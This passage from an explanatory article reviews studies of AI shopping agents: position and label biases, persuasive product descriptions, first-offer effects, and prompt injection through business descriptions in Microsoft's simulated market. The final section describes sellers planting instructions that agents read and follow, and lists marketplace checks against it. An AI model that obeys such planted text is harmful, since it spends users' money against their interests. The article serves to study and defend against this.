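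The paper counts GPT-4.1 among the resistant models, but a caption in the blog post describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini. The small model Qwen3-14b sent the manipulator very little money, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

### Position, labels and honest wording

A seller can influence these agents without lying. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy something suitable for a typical person. Across nearly 4,000 choices per model, they shuffled the products' positions and randomly changed their prices, ratings and labels to separate the effect of each.

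The statistical model gives every product a score, which each feature raises or lowers. Adding *b* to the score multiplies the odds that the agent chooses the product by e^*b*. For Claude, the shop's "Overall Pick" recommendation label added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. The label would therefore raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 24% (odds of 2.9 to 9).

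The table shows how each change affects a product that starts with a 10% chance. The figures in the top row follow from the published estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

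For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving to the top row helped a seller about as much as halving the price. GPT-4.1 chose more often from the first column, Claude from the middle two, and Gemini from the third and fourth, so no column was best for all three.

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and they still had position biases when they received the products as a plain list of data instead of a web page. They became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the shop's recommendation when told to prioritise price.

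Allouah and colleagues then had another language model rewrite one product's description, with instructions not to invent features. The rewrite had no statistically significant effect in three quarters of the tests, but in the rest the effect could be large. One phone case gained 23.6 percentage points of market share when Gemini was shopping. On average, the rewritten products gained about 3 to 6 points, depending on which model was shopping.

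The vague request probably made all these effects larger, because it gave the agents no preferences. When the request named a budget, colour or brand, the three models almost always followed it. But several products usually meet a user's stated requirements, and the choice among them can still be influenced.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for any position in Microsoft's search results, although both had clear position preferences in the mock shop. The difference may be due to the smaller amount of data in Microsoft's test and to how the agents chose. Microsoft's agents talked to businesses first, while agents in the mock shop had to decide from a single page.

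### Which weaknesses have shrunk?

Tests from 2026 suggest that capable models rarely just pick the first item in a list. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels and showed each choice in both orders. Five models, all small, picked the first hotel at least 88% of the time. The other 23 passed a lenient test for responding to the hotels themselves, but one of them still picked the first hotel about 81% of the time.

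Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared five models with data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents looked at more products than people do, and a low ranking hurt a product's chances less. Position affected the agents' final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) still reports a strong bias towards the first option.

Newer models still respond to labels and sales language. A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, with the same title as the mock-shop study, reports the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro: position biases, a penalty for sponsored products and a benefit from the shop's recommendation. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how models choose between software tools. Adding superlatives to a tool's description raised its share to between 93% and 100% for three models but left it at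 48% for Claude, where an even split would be 50%. The researchers had not planned this comparison between models, so the exact differences need confirming.

More reasoning seems to help less against misleading text than against position bias. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) found that text in search results could still steer Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that for most models more reasoning made little or no difference. A likely reason is that a model can work out that a product's place in a list is irrelevant, but a claim about the product looks like evidence, and more reasoning doesn't show whether it is true.

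A capable agent can also spend more than its user would like without anyone manipulating it. Given identical choices, GPT-5.4 booked hotels at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Kireyev estimates that GPT-5.4 would pay $107 more a night for one extra point in a hotel's review score, while the smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano, would pay $500 more. Kireyev gave the models no user to represent, so neither figure is wrong in itself. But a company that switches its agent to a cheaper model could unintentionally change what its users buy.

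None of these tests repeats Microsoft's experiment in which proposals arrive one after another, so they cannot show whether newer models are more likely to wait for a second offer.

### Fast replies and late bids

Timing mattered in the older auctions too, but bidders there usually did better by acting late, as with hotel bids in the travel game, whose rules rewarded waiting. In Microsoft's market, businesses gain by making proposals early because customers' agents tend to accept the first one, although no rule requires them to.

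A marketplace could still change its rules to reduce the advantage of replying first, for example by holding all proposals for 30 seconds and then delivering them together in random order. Businesses would no longer gain from replying in one second instead of ten, but customers might not benefit if their agents still take the first proposal they read. If three suitable restaurants offer the same meal for $9, $11 and $13, such an agent would pay $11 on average, while one that compares the proposals would pay $9.

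Who goes first also matters when language models trade by posting prices. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the opening offer influenced the first offers from the other side, even though the rules let those agents ignore it. Naming a price first tended to be a disadvantage in Vernon Smith's experiments with people, but it could be an advantage against a language model if the opening offer also moves the final price towards it.

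Microsoft's results partly support the older finding that a market's rules can matter as much as its traders, but the effect of the rules depended on the model. When searches returned up to three results, the best and worst models in the table were $450 apart. Raising the limit to 100 cost Claude Sonnet 4 $1,200, far more than that gap, but cost GPT-4o only $100.

The comparison with the older markets has limits. The researchers created about three businesses to suit each customer and made sure that no customer's order was contained in another's. Customers therefore hardly competed with one another, and the rush for the same hotel rooms that ruined scores in the travel game could not happen. The customers and businesses also did not learn from experience. Teams in the supply chain game copied one another's exploit, but Microsoft's businesses could not discover that fast replies win sales.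 Real businesses would discover this, and a market full of instant, careless proposals might work worse than the simulation suggests.

### When the other side can write anything

Opponents of the older programs had to find a weakness in the rules or in a program's strategy, but a business in Microsoft's market could exploit an agent by writing a sentence in its own description. An agent reads that description to learn about the business, and its language model may also follow instructions it finds there. Kasbah's agents were not vulnerable to this because they processed only prices and yes-or-no answers.

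Limiting agents to messages like Kasbah's would prevent the attack, but it would also remove the conversations in which Microsoft's agents learned about parking or live music. Without that information, they would go back to buying the cheapest meal, whether or not it met the customer's other requirements.

A marketplace can limit the damage without removing the conversations. Microsoft's proposals already list items and prices in a fixed format, so code that enforces a price limit could check the items too. The marketplace could also verify awards and extras and show them separately from the business's own text. These checks would stop an agent from paying for the wrong dish or relying on an invented award. They would not stop planted text from steering it to a restaurant that sells the right dish, has live music and charges $2 more than its competitor.
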